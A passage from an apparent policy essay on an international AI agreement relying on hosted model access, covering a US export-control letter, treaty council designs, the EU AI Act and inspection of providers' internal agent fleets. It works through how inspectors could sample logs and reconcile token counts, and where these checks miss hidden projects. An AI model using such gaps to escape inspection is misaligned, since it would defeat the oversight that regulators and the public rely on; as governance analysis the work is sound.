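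The essay concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". Giving a foreigner the weights would probably be a release under American export law, so that law fits the transfer of a model better than the use of a hosted one. A regime built on hosted access would need laws that fit hosted use better than transfer, and every member country would probably have to pass one.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

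Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government might use to restrict a model. The stricter test is whether the model gives an adversary something new. The looser test is whether the model has a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available. A scaffold would rarely meet the stricter test, because its builder can usually get similar results from another company's model. The looser test would cover almost every good scaffold. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the looser test because it takes less expertise to apply, and says that no published standard yet links the government's model test results to restrictions. An international regime would need to publish such a standard before its first cut-off, or every cut-off would look like the June letter.

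### Customers abroad and rival powers

In June, foreign customers learned that they could lose access to a model overnight because of a letter they were not allowed to read. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether they should have internal controls to establish users' nationality. If an agreement required all strong models to stay on their providers' servers, a hospital in Brazil or a carmaker in Germany could no longer choose a strong model that nobody in Washington could switch off.

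Scher and colleagues treat this dependence partly as a tool. They suggest that the regime could bar countries outside it from using AI models through APIs, which would give those countries a reason to join. But the countries that host the models could also threaten to cut off access in unrelated disputes, and they would still be tempted to do so to countries that had joined.

China would have particular reason to refuse an arrangement in which its companies used American models under American orders. It would presumably insist on hosting its own models, and then each country would control its own providers while the other had to trust it. MIRI's draft agreement would make that hard to change, because its governing council begins with only two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree, even to inspect a suspicious site. Either country could therefore block an inspection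 of its own providers.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead proposes a council of fifteen countries, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council would take most decisions by majority vote, and a majority could order an inspection of an American laboratory over US objections. This would suit the Brazilian hospital better, but the United States and China seem much less likely to sign it.

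Scher and colleagues mention two stronger guarantees, though their draft does not adopt them. Each power could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chip clusters, or countries could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize it if an owner left the agreement. Both ideas address withdrawal, but hosts in a neutral country would also make it harder for one government to cut off foreign customers with a letter. Those hosts would need copies of the weights, though, which would create more places to steal them from. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues still write that the political will for even the basic agreement does not exist.

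### The providers' own agents

Customer vetting, rate limits and usage records apply to customers, but a provider's own staff can also build scaffolds around its models, without signing up or being billed, and limited only by the number of chips the company is willing to spare. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running simultaneously on its most-used internal platform. If each agent sent one request a minute, they would send about 43 million a day, more than 200 times the 200,000 a day sent by the hypothetical research group in earlier sections.

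Much of this work is surely ordinary programming, and Anthropic presumably keeps logs of it, but MIRI's draft would give no outsider a general right to read them. Unlike customers, a provider's engineers can also run the model without its filters, see its private reasoning, and train it further, up to whatever limit the agreement allows. If an agreement froze training, these engineers would probably be better placed than anyone else to build scaffolds.

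An inspector could at least estimate how much of a provider's computing goes to its own use. Nuclear inspectors compare the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves it and ask about the difference. Inspectors of AI providers could compare the text that the chips generated with the text that customers paid for. Suppose a provider's monitored chips produced 10 trillion tokens in a day, customers' bills account for 8 trillion and the company declares 2 trillion as internal use. If the inspectors' measurement could be wrong by 5%, they could miss 500 billion tokens. A fleet of 30,000 agents, each writing 20 tokens a second continuously, produces about 52 billion a day, so nine such fleets could go undetected. The comparison also wouldn't show what any of the agents were doing.

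Somebody has to read the logs to find out what the agents are doing. Random sampling works much better among these agents than among customers. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 agents are working on a prohibited project, and an evaluator reads the logs of 200 randomly chosen agents each day.

- One day: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% chance of reading at least one of the 30
- Ten days: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, 50 of them belonging to prohibited builders, the same ten days of reading would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the 50. Inside the company, eight or nine people could do the work at twenty minutes a log. The internal logs also mostly describe the company's own business, so reading them intrudes far less on other people's privacy. On this estimate, providers' internal use should be easier to oversee than their customers' use, if the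 provider lets evaluators in and keeps complete logs. The provider could still run the prohibited project on a different platform and leave it out of the sample.

### Resident evaluators, auditors and the EU

The draft would place auditors from the United States and China in selected organisations, including some that used to do AI research, and most large providers would qualify. American nuclear power plants offer a precedent, since each has two resident federal inspectors who check the logs and talk to the staff. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, imagined something similar at OpenAI if the company promised to stop frontier training and work only on products.

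Scher called this part of the plan a question mark. A research ban would be easier to check because there are relatively few top researchers, Scher said, but only while people do most of the research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. One company's internal platform now runs six times that many agents. Once AI systems do the research, Scher said, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is using a model for AI development, which "looks like a much harder problem".

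In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should host embedded third-party evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could monitor the companies' internal agents if the companies showed them the logs. But the promises cover only two companies, which can withdraw them, and neither has given the evaluators power to stop anything.

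Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An external auditor normally checks whether a company follows its own controls. If those controls don't cover ambitious scaffolds, a company could run any number of them and still pass the audit. No Chinese company signed, so the accord could not reassure Beijing.

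Of the three, only the European Union has legal powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Of the existing arrangements, this comes closest to the combination of inspection, cut-off and appeal that a regime would need.

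The Act covers internal use only in part. It applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and its preamble largely exempts models used purely for internal processes, but not those that pose systemic risk. The Commission could therefore probably ask how Anthropic's staff use a model that Europeans can buy. It would have much weaker grounds for asking about a model that Anthropic had never sold, since the Act excludes research and testing before release. This gap would matter less under a freeze on training, because companies would have few unsold models left. But the Commission's strongest sanction is to remove a model from the European market, which would not stop a company's agents in California from using it.

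### Power in a few companies

Overseeing AI through hosted access would give a few companies a great deal of power. They would hold records of how everyone else's best software worked and could decide who could build more of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted other companies' scaffolds partly for commercial reasons, in their disputes over OpenClaw and Cursor. A training freeze would increase the companies' power because no newcomer could train a competing model, and the leading companies' governments would share in the advantage. A provider could also study its customers' designs and improve on them with its own uncapped agents, while the regime monitored only the customers.

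Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection, that their agreement would enable authoritarian government. They admit that governments could abuse it, but argue that continuing on the present course is far more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, control over the most powerful technology would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". The agreement would prevent this and give countries time to set up better institutions. They add that multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse.

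For anyone who expects superintelligence soon, this is a strong argument for an agreement. It is a weaker argument for hosted access, because a country could sign the agreement and still let people run permitted models on their own machines. The fair comparison is between an agreement with compulsory hosting and one without it. Compulsory hosting would make outsiders' scaffolds easier to see, but it would also give a few hosts power over everyone else. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous scaffolds on permitted models turn out to be, which nobody knows.

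One advantage of having few providers is that inspectors can be present at all of them, which would be impossible for every organisation that downloads an open model. This helps only if the inspectors also examine what the providers themselves do, and no present arrangement guarantees that.

Two rules could reduce the danger. The first would require providers to serve every customer on equal terms and to refuse service only on listed grounds, as telephone companies traditionally had to. Providers would then be less free to act early on suspicion, but step four depends on their being able to do so. The second would separate hosting from building, so that a company that ran a permitted model for others could not build scaffolds on it. The EU similarly requires operators of electricity transmission grids to be independent of companies that generate power. This rule would force Anthropic to give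 up either Claude Code or hosting Claude for others, and OpenAI to give up either Codex or its API. Governments that rely on these companies for their own AI would be reluctant to impose it.
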